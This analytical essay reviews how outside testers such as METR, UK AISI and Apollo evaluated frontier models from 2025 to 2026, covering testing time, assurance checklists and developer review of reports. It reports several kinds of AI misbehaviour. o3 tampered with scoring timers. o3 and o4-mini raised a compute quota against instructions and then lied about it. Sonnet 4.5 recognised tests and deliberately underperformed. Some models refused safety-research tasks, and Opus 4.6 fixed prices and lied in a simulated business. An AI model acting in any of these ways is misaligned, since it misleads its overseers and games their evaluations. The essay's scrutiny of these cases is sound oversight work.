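The table draws on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card (2025) and *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), and on Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figures come from its reports, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. That list is weaker evidence than the system cards because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person only spot-checked the results. It also omits launches without a published testing time, so these testing windows may not be typical of the industry.

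| Launch | Tester | Version tested | Time | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February | METR | "An earlier checkpoint" | 7 days | OpenAI: "quick experiments" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | METR | – | About a week | METR, quoted by miclchen: "conducted in a single week" |
| o3 and o4-mini, April | METR | "Earlier checkpoints" | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI: "spanned 15 days"; METR, quoted by miclchen: "only three weeks" |
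| GPT-5, August | METR | Checkpoints, the first received on July 10 | Three weeks | METR, quoted by miclchen: "took place over three weeks" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September | UK AISI | "An early snapshot" | A week at most | Anthropic: "on fairly short notice" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September | Apollo Research | "An early snapshot" | Under a week, according to Charnock and colleagues | Anthropic: "on fairly short notice" |
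| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | METR | Checkpoints, the first received on November 4 | Two weeks | METR, quoted by miclchen: "took place over two weeks" |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | UK AISI | "An early snapshot" | 8 days | Anthropic: "open-ended testing, at their discretion" |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | CAISI | An earlier snapshot without refusal training | A one-week window | Anthropic: "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming" |

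The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

GPT-4.5 had one of the lightest tests. OpenAI opened its card by reporting "extensive safety evaluations" and no significant increase in risk. METR contributed a week of quick experiments to these evaluations, using a scaffold that suited o1 rather than GPT-4.5, and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. This testing was probably enough, since OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model. OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal results, which were consistent with METR's findings. METR thought checking a developer's own results in this way was promising.

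### How o3 cheated on METR's tests

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints "as well as the final launch candidate models," but a few lines later it wrote that METR had evaluated earlier checkpoints. A reader who stopped at the first statement would probably assume that METR's scores were for the final o3.

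METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models outperformed other public models and METR's projections from past trends. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring code, for example by changing the timer so that it recorded a tiny running time.

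METR gave successful hacks a score of zero. If it had missed them, o3 would have looked more capable than it was, so a rushed test can overestimate a model as well as underestimate it. Five cases in 24 runs is a rate of 21%, but the sample is too small to make that precise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 40%.

METR could not establish whether o3 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It noticed nothing suspicious in the model's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show up there. OpenAI wrote that detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. METR did not think its results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

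OpenAI warned in both the GPT-4.5 and o3 cards that testing a model's abilities after training allows only "limited safety assurances." It suggested testing models during development, testing for sandbagging, and allowing for known gaps between measured and best performance. A longer test just before launch would help with sandbagging and the performance gaps, but not with testing during development.

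Apollo found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on its tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against the wishes of its developer or user. The models still deceived people in some scenarios. In one, Apollo gave a model a quota of 100 computing credits for an urgent job that needed more, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms, such as a model hiding a mistake that leaves a user with faulty code.

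Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3's hacking ability. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

OpenAI also named the two government institutes. It had given US AISI early access to test hacking and biology, and UK AISI access to test hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and an early version of the safeguards. In its section on outside assessments, OpenAI summarised the three private testers' findings on o3 but gave none from either institute.

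After the launch, in June, METR published more about the cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). For this work, it picked out runs with unusually high scores on its AI research tasks and read them by hand. METR had seen similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, and concluded that the problem was not specific to one model or developer.

### Was Claude Sonnet 4.5 honest, or did it recognise the tests?

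Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday, September 22, 2025, and released the model the following Monday, which left five working days for testing. Apollo's time with the model is less certain. Charnock and colleagues write in a footnote that both testers had less than a week, but later in the paper they give the period as one week. miclchen quotes the footnote but attributes it to "Stein et al.," apparently by mistake, since the paper has no author named Stein.

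OpenAI had summarised METR's o3 report in its own words, but Anthropic printed statements from both testers. Anthropic called the versions it shared "late pre-deployment snapshots," while the testers wrote of "an early snapshot." Both descriptions can be accurate if the snapshot came late in training but before the final version, though "late" makes the tests sound closer to the released product.

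UK AISI called its work "a preliminary exploration." It tested the model in situations that indicated it would be replaced, and measured how often it acted to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. In 16.6% of cases, Sonnet 4.5's responses included an unprompted statement that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. The institute said these figures were useful for comparing models but did not show how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

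Apollo's results had the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5 used strategic deception in 0% of cases, against up to 12% for the comparison models on some tasks. But it referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, against 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some of the tests, it was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo found evidence that the model deliberately did worse when it saw clues that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Apollo said it could not rule out that the low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness."

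That caveat affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models each lie in 10% of the situations they think are real, and never when they suspect a test. One recognises half of a tester's scenarios as tests and lies in 5% of them. The other recognises 90% and lies in 1%. The tester would find that the second model lies a fifth as often as the first, although both lie equally often when they think a situation is real.

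Anthropic found the testers' results "generally consistent with our own understanding." It had seen the same problem in its own automated tests, where the model objected to or pointed out suspected tests in about 13% of conversations, and it called this an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Anthropic still believed that the model was generally very safe. It argued that the model's behaviour in testing had largely matched its behaviour in internal and external pilot use, and that many of the less obvious scenarios had never made the model suspicious. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from Anthropic, and a tester with less than a week had little chance to check it.

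In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic called the model "our most aligned frontier model yet" and wrote that its training had reduced deception, among other behaviours. The announcement did not mention UK AISI, Apollo, or the model's tendency to recognise tests. It therefore did not borrow outside testers' authority, and it linked to the system card for details. Anthropic also had a good deal of its own evidence. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the company's suite of risky scenarios. But Anthropic wrote in the card that the model's awareness of being tested made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. The announcement could have included a short version of that caveat next to the claim about deception.

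### How a later version can behave differently

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Each round of this training can change its behaviour in a different direction. While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that some snapshots did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, and others did better on hacking or autonomy. It therefore used the best score from any snapshot in its own assessment of dangerous abilities, which an outside tester with a single snapshot can't do.

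Some behaviours also appear only partway through training. In reviewing Sonnet 4.5's later training, Anthropic referred to a period "when evaluation awareness emerged." A tester with a snapshot from before that period would have missed this important behaviour.

The clearest example from 2025 is UK AISI's eight-day test of an early snapshot of Opus 4.5. The institute reported that the snapshot mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did: 12.7% of the time versus 26.5% when neither model reasoned first, and 17.1% versus 36.3% when both did. Directly below the institute's statement, Anthropic disclosed that the released version talked about being tested somewhat more than the snapshot had, so the improvement in the product was probably smaller than UK AISI had measured. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, the main subject of the test, and expected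 that the institute's tests would find no evidence of sabotage in the final model either.

Anthropic deserves credit for comparing the versions and publishing a difference that made the result less flattering. But it made the comparison itself, and outsiders would have needed the final model to repeat it.

Because red-teaming for biological risks took longer than automated tests, Anthropic did it on an earlier snapshot of the model with the refusal training removed. It concluded from automated scores that the snapshot was as capable as the released model. CAISI examined whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory procedures and new ideas for biological threats. Anthropic did not report CAISI's findings where it described this test. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that red-teaming by "various third parties" had shown some increase in risk, but not enough to require more protections.

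Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 was below its next threshold for weapons risks, the point at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It admitted that this was "less clear" than it would have liked, so CAISI's own findings would have been particularly useful.

### What testers cannot do in a week

Charnock and colleagues write that testers given three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. These testers usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build suitable software around the model or rerun tests that failed.

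New tests matter because a new model may have problems that earlier models did not. UK AISI's September tests of Sonnet 4.5 built on an early version of a tool Anthropic had shared and a scenario it had published. Reusing them made sense given the short time, but it made the outside check less independent, since Anthropic and the institute could both miss the same problems. The institute was already working to make its tests more realistic and rigorous, but could not finish before the launch.

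Getting a model's best performance also takes repeated attempts, as METR had found with o1-preview. METR's GPT-4.5 test used software tuned for a different model, so the half-hour time horizon could be too low. OpenAI warned in the same card that its own dangerous-capability tests gave only a lower bound, and that more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside partners had seen.

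Repeating a test is most valuable when the first result is surprising. After o3 tampered with the timer, METR could have learned more by running the task hundreds of times, changing the instructions and checking whether a plain ban on cheating stopped the tampering. After Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 was more honest in conversations where it suspected a test, the obvious next step was to make the scenarios less recognisable and measure deception again. Apollo could then have said how much of the model's good score depended on recognising the tests.

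### What UK AISI added in its longer account of Opus 4.5

UK AISI later published a full account of its Opus 4.5 work in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). In simulated scenarios, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its tasks, which included research on changing or monitoring itself or another model, gave it chances to do the work badly on purpose.

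The system card reported the main result, that the institute "found no instances of research sabotage." The case study also explains how that result was reached. An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. People then reviewed a subset of these and judged all of the ones they reviewed to be false alarms, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for doing a task less effectively. The case study does not completely rule out that some were real attempts, but the best guess it offers is that the model occasionally misunderstood the scenario. The finding of "no instances" therefore depended on human judgement about ambiguous cases.

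The case study also gives a better explanation of the model's refusals. In the card, the institute reported that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently declined to help with safety research. Souly and colleagues varied one feature of the scenarios at a time to find out why. Telling the model that the research could lead to its own replacement made no overall difference, but the models refused far more often when the research aimed, for example, to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself than when it aimed to improve a model's mathematics. Sonnet 4.5 also once declined to help the researchers format the text of their test scenarios because the research involved deception.

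They also checked whether the tests looked real. To do this, they took records of institute staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and recreated the same tasks in their simulation. When they asked models to pick the simulated version from a pair, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing. But models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Better software will not fully solve this problem, since testing how a model behaves in a high-stakes situation requires putting it in one.

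According to the case study, these tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. The institute's statement in the card does not mention this limitation, but even UK AISI's much shorter post about the same work, *Investigating models for misalignment*, includes it and calls the results "encouraging initial evidence."

Changing versions affected even the longer study. For one comparison, the researchers had to use the released Opus 4.5 instead of the snapshot because of "availability issues." They expected the results to be representative because the two versions had scored very similarly on other measures of the same kind.

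### The 20-business-day standard

Two documents from 2025, both quoted by miclchen, suggest that outside testers need about four weeks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the bloc's AI law, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods." AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, describes the same period as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems."

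None of the tests in the table lasted that long. METR tested o3 and GPT-5 for three weeks each (about 15 business days), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks (about 10) and GPT-4.5 for one week (about 5). UK AISI tested Opus 4.5 for eight days, or six business days if the institute counted weekends. The GPT-5 test came closest, since METR received its first checkpoint exactly 20 business days before the release, though it may not have had access throughout.

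OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 before the Code came out in July 2025, so this does not mean that they broke a rule. Charnock and colleagues write that the Code "requires" 20 days, but the words "appropriate for most" are softer. The Code also has exceptions. According to Future of Life Institute's summary, a company does not need outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. AEF-1's wording would cover a new kind of model more clearly than a modest upgrade, so GPT-4.5 might reasonably need less than 20 days. That is harder to argue for o3, whose abilities exceeded METR's projections.

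Some companies reported longer testing windows. Google DeepMind's longest window for Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute, and xAI's longest for Grok 4 was more than five weeks. Neither company named its testers, so readers have no independent account to check those figures against. OpenAI and Anthropic gave some testers less time but let the public see who they were and at least part of what they found.

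### Could companies allow more time?

Companies can reply that they release models too quickly for month-long tests. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5. Pausing work on each model for a four-week outside test would have taken up half of that time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests need more staff to oversee and may delay releases. They also point out that a model can change a lot in 20 business days, so a tester who starts a month early may test a version that doesn't resemble the final product.

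Short tests can find real problems. METR caught o3 tampering with its scores within three weeks, and UK AISI and Apollo both noticed within about a week that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests unusually often. The number of days can also understate the work involved, because a tester that works with the same developer repeatedly can prepare between launches. UK AISI designed some of its Opus 4.5 scenarios after trying Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5, and it had built more realistic software since September. Its eight days with the new snapshot therefore produced more than they would have without that preparation.

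These are good reasons to run short tests, but they do not make it more convincing when a short test finds nothing. A longer test also does not have to delay the launch. Throughout the later stages of Sonnet 4.5's training, Anthropic gave its own staff several early snapshots to use. It could have given one of them to UK AISI and Apollo at the same time, which would have taken staff time and created some security risk but would not have delayed the release. The testers could have designed and debugged their tests on that snapshot, then spent the final week rerunning the most important ones on the version Anthropic planned to release. OpenAI had already done part of this with o3 by giving outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates.

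## August 2025 to March 2026: What testers could see, publish and conclude

Even with plenty of time, a tester who only sends prompts and reads answers can't tell whether the developer trained the model to hide its reasoning, or has an internal tool that makes the model far more capable. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it asked OpenAI about such things and based part of its conclusion on the answers.

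GPT-5 combines a fast model with a slower one that reasons before it answers, and METR tested the slower one. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rounds this to 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. After three weeks of work, METR tentatively concluded that:

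- GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster.
- It was unlikely to be able to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development.
- It was unlikely to be able to copy itself and keep running outside human control.
- All of this would probably remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

These conclusions go well beyond METR's result for o1-preview, where it could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR could conclude more this time partly because of what OpenAI told it.

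### How the assurance checklist worked

METR first measured GPT-5's abilities and looked for signs of sandbagging in its chain of thought. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. METR then identified the assumptions needed to take these results at face value and asked OpenAI about them in what it called an assurance checklist. Finally, it judged the risk using both the test results and OpenAI's answers.

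OpenAI printed a summary of the main assumptions and some of its answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide information or distort the results | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The model could sandbag without any sign in its chain of thought |
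| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | Its measured abilities fit the trend, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | METR's experience with older models might not apply |
| METR's results matched OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or tool that drastically improved performance | METR could have badly underestimated the model |

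The first assumption shows how METR's conclusion can depend on OpenAI's answer. Suppose METR thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. If the model reasons openly, reading its chain of thought would reveal sandbagging 90% of the time, so finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model has learned to keep signs of sandbagging out of its reasoning, the same check might work only 10% of the time, and finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%. METR sees the same result in both cases, so it needs OpenAI to tell it which one applies.

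METR had no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging and believed a sufficiently capable model could deliberately undermine its tests. It thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to be that capable, partly because of background information from OpenAI.

METR used a similar checklist in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It wrote that it had "not independently verified" OpenAI's assurances and assumed they were true. For one assumption, the public could not see even a summary of OpenAI's answer. METR had projected an upper limit of 20 hours for the time horizon of OpenAI's models over the next six months. In the table of assurances, the entry supporting this limit records only that OpenAI shared confidential information.

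Unverified answers are still much better than none. METR told OpenAI that the background information made it much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-release evaluations, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the GPT-5 work "a big step forward". Specific answers also make a company easier to hold to account. If OpenAI had such a tool and denied it, an employee who saw the answer would know it was false.

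The checklist did not help with timing. METR pointed out that the risks it studied could arise while OpenAI was using the model internally, or if someone stole the model. By the time METR got access, the best moment to prevent those risks would already have passed. METR therefore also considered whether its conclusions would hold for a somewhat better model.

### Could OpenAI have blocked the report?

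OpenAI reviewed METR's public report on GPT-5 before METR published it. In an online discussion, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted:

- details and exact wording of the checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on August 1, six days before the launch

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's "conclusions or tone." Sato also agreed with a reader that METR should have specified which GPT-5 model it tested, and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point.

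METR described such reviews more fully in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. METR made no changes that it considered problematic, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

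METR did not need permission to publish results that depended only on access the public now had, such as a time horizon measured on the released model. But its conclusions about risk relied on OpenAI's confidential answers, which made the conclusions more convincing and also gave OpenAI the power to block their publication.

METR's statement is good evidence that the review did not distort this report. METR knew what it had changed, and it drew attention to OpenAI's veto when it could have kept quiet. But the statement doesn't show how often developers block reports, because readers never see the blocked ones. A tester might also soften a draft before sending it, to avoid a dispute or protect its future access. There is no evidence that METR did this, but readers can't check.

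Developers have a legitimate reason to review reports, which is to protect secrets, and they would probably share less without a review. METR (2026) again defended sharing technical details in confidence in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers can protect secrets without a veto over conclusions. A contract could let the developer remove specific facts, require the tester to mark each removal, and leave the conclusions to the tester. Companies have already accepted similar terms in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They had no right to approve the industry-level report, and METR called this arrangement "a meaningful improvement over previous arrangements".

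### What OpenAI told the public at launch

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), does not mention METR. Under a heading about biological risk, OpenAI wrote that it had rigorously tested the model and had done 5,000 hours of red-teaming "with partners like the CAISI and UK AISI."

In the system card, OpenAI attributed more than 5,000 hours of work to over 400 external testers and experts, an average of about 12 hours each. As well as biology, their work covered planning violent attacks, general jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. OpenAI gave no hours for either government institute in its account of their tests. A reader who had not seen the system card would probably conclude that the two institutes did much of this work and that all of it concerned biology.

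The announcement also left out the institutes' most useful contribution. OpenAI had given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and non-public information about how they worked. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals, and one that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was patching this one, and that in practice anyone developing it would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban. Saying in the announcement that a government tester had found a complete bypass, and that OpenAI was fixing it, would have been more informative than a number of hours and arguably a better advertisement for outside testing.

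Microsoft's red team gave one of the most favourable outside verdicts in the card, concluding that GPT-5's reasoning model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. The team tested extensively, running almost a million automated conversations, but Microsoft is hardly a disinterested tester, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 on Microsoft's computers. OpenAI did not use this verdict in the announcement.

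In the card, OpenAI presented METR's findings carefully, calling them tentative, printing the assumptions behind them and including METR's criticism of the timing. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement that an outside group had examined whether people could lose control of the model.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own risk report

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were safe. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists such reviews separately from evaluations of models. A reviewer asks whether the evidence supports each step of the argument and what the developer has left out, and may run no new tests.

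The argument concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic had already released. It made three general claims about Opus 4:

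- It was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic also considered nine ways sabotage could happen, including poor work on safety research, tampering with the training data of future models, and escape from the company's control.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. METR accepted the first claim, mostly agreed with the other two, and raised three significant issues:

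- **Goals that need no reasoning.** Anthropic argued that a model with hidden motives would probably give itself away. METR thought a model could learn to act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything about it.
- **Recognising tests.** METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to spot a test without reasoning about it, so its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.
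- **The difficulty of sabotage.** Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data. If the company had few precautions, simple actions might be enough.

METR also raised nine minor issues. For example, Anthropic had treated the model's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this barely any evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable.

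None of these criticisms changed METR's overall view, largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited. They would matter more for a stronger model.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR began the official review on August 20, 2025, and published it on October 28. During the review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal critique, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. It also let METR talk to Apollo about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4, and completed an assurance checklist like the one METR had used for GPT-5.

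Anthropic first said in a checklist answer that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This exchange is the best evidence in either case that checklist answers need follow-up questions. Anthropic does not seem to have been hiding anything, but a company can be wrong about how it trained its own model. OpenAI had given METR a similar assurance about GPT-5.

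METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review, and it found no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's. One interview is a weak check, but the method could work well with more people. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

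Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR compared the public and private versions of the report, confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut, and found the cuts reasonable as protection against misuse and competitors. Such a review partly solves the problem of secrecy, because an outsider who has read the missing passages can tell the public whether they matter. METR said the only redactions material to its assessment concerned how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of that information to the public report.

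Anthropic had the right to check the text of METR's review under a non-disclosure agreement, but it changed nothing and agreed to link to the review. METR published all the checklist questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI had published summaries of some answers, while METR redacted the exact wording of the checklist. The public could not compare the full questions with the full answers in either case.

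METR's influence on the report also makes METR's final verdict harder to interpret. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of METR's criticisms before publication. This was a benefit of the review, but it means METR was agreeing with an argument it had helped to improve. Readers saw only the three significant issues that remained in October.

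### The second review, in March 2026

Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage report for every future model more capable than Opus 4.5. It released the next one, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 5, 2026, and said the model's *Sabotage Risk Report* would follow shortly. METR (2026) published its review on March 12, five weeks after the launch, so customers could not have used it when they first decided whether to trust the model.

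METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews with an appendix explaining how they differed. This was an improvement on the pilot because readers could follow how METR's assessment had changed. METR expected the final public report to resemble the March 3 version but not necessarily to match it word for word. Reviewers, like testers given an early snapshot, may therefore examine a different version from the one the public gets. METR promised another review if later changes materially affected its opinions. It followed the same procedure in May 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026).

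For the March review, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public report, shared a draft of the internal critique and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). When METR reviewed the February version, it used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from several unreleased tests, in addition to Anthropic's evidence (METR, 2026).

### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

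In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic called its safety evaluation "the most comprehensive we have yet attempted." The outside tests of the model's alignment were much more limited. UK AISI had three working days. It looked mainly for sabotage of AI safety research, as it had with Opus 4.5, and found none. It also compared the model with two earlier ones:

| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
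|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

The second and third rows weaken the apparent good news in the first. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising tests when asked, but much less likely to mention them unprompted. In 2025, testers had treated such comments as a warning that good behaviour might not be genuine. If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, a low number of comments is no longer very reassuring. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own research and wrote that the model was "not consistently forthright about this awareness."

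UK AISI's statement was more complete than the one in the Opus 4.5 card because it included the warning that such tests could miss rare or carefully timed sabotage. UK AISI also later confirmed that its conclusions about the snapshot seemed to apply to the final model. With Opus 4.5, readers had to rely on Anthropic for that comparison.

CAISI had one week to test the model's hacking ability. It gave the model hundreds of challenges, had it assist human experts with real tasks, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic published no scores from this work and no conclusion by CAISI about the danger.

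In a short section on third-party assessments, Anthropic named CAISI and UK AISI and wrote that their work gave "a more thorough understanding of potential risks before deployment." This is fair, though Anthropic did not mention there how little time the two institutes had. It introduced the section with "our continued effort to partner with external experts," the phrase it and OpenAI had both used in 2024.

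### Why Apollo gave no assessment

Apollo received early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, less than two weeks before the launch. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, Anthropic reported that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but that the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo believed it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. The summary ends with a warning not to treat this work as "evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

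Apollo therefore provided no evidence about whether the model is safe. Apollo specialises in detecting deception, and it thought that its existing methods could not give a useful answer in the time available. That is a reason for caution about other tests in which the model could tell that it was being tested, including those by UK AISI and Anthropic.

Anthropic had more ways to deal with the problem. It looked at how people inside and outside the company had used the model. It also ran experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, which an outsider who can only send prompts cannot do. Anthropic did not think the model's awareness of tests was preventing the company from finding important problems. It may have been right, but Apollo's work does not independently support that view.

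It is less clear whether Apollo should have published its preliminary results. The 0% deception rate it reported for Sonnet 4.5 is easy to quote without the warning that came with it, so Apollo was probably safer giving no assessment of Opus 4.6. But it could have reported how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested, without drawing a conclusion about alignment. That figure would have been especially interesting because UK AISI saw such comments in only 2.3% of its tests.

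Another outside test suggests how less obvious scenarios can help. Andon Labs, which tests how well models can run a business, had Opus 4.6 manage a simulated vending machine company. The test was mainly meant to measure ability, but the model tried to fix prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it did not send. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profits, so this may not be how it normally behaves. Anthropic published the findings in the card and advised developers to be careful with such instructions.

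Anthropic also deserves credit for printing Apollo's statement. It wrote that Apollo's work "did not yield conclusive results" and did not include Apollo in its summary of third-party assessments. It could have left Apollo out entirely, or written only that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, which would have been true but would have sounded like a pass. If companies mention only the testers who reach a conclusion, readers will think outside testing works better than it does.

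## April to August 2026: The Mythos and GPT-5.6 launches

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It cited partners' early use of the model and mentioned discussions with US officials, but named no independent tester. The system card did include sections on external testing, including one about Andon Labs.

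Within weeks, Anthropic and its staff were citing outside tests in public as evidence of how powerful the model was.

### Outside tests as proof of ability

UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI also tested it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

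Mythos Preview could not finish another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. UK AISI also noted that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, opened with that caveat and reported that Anthropic's claims were still unsettled.

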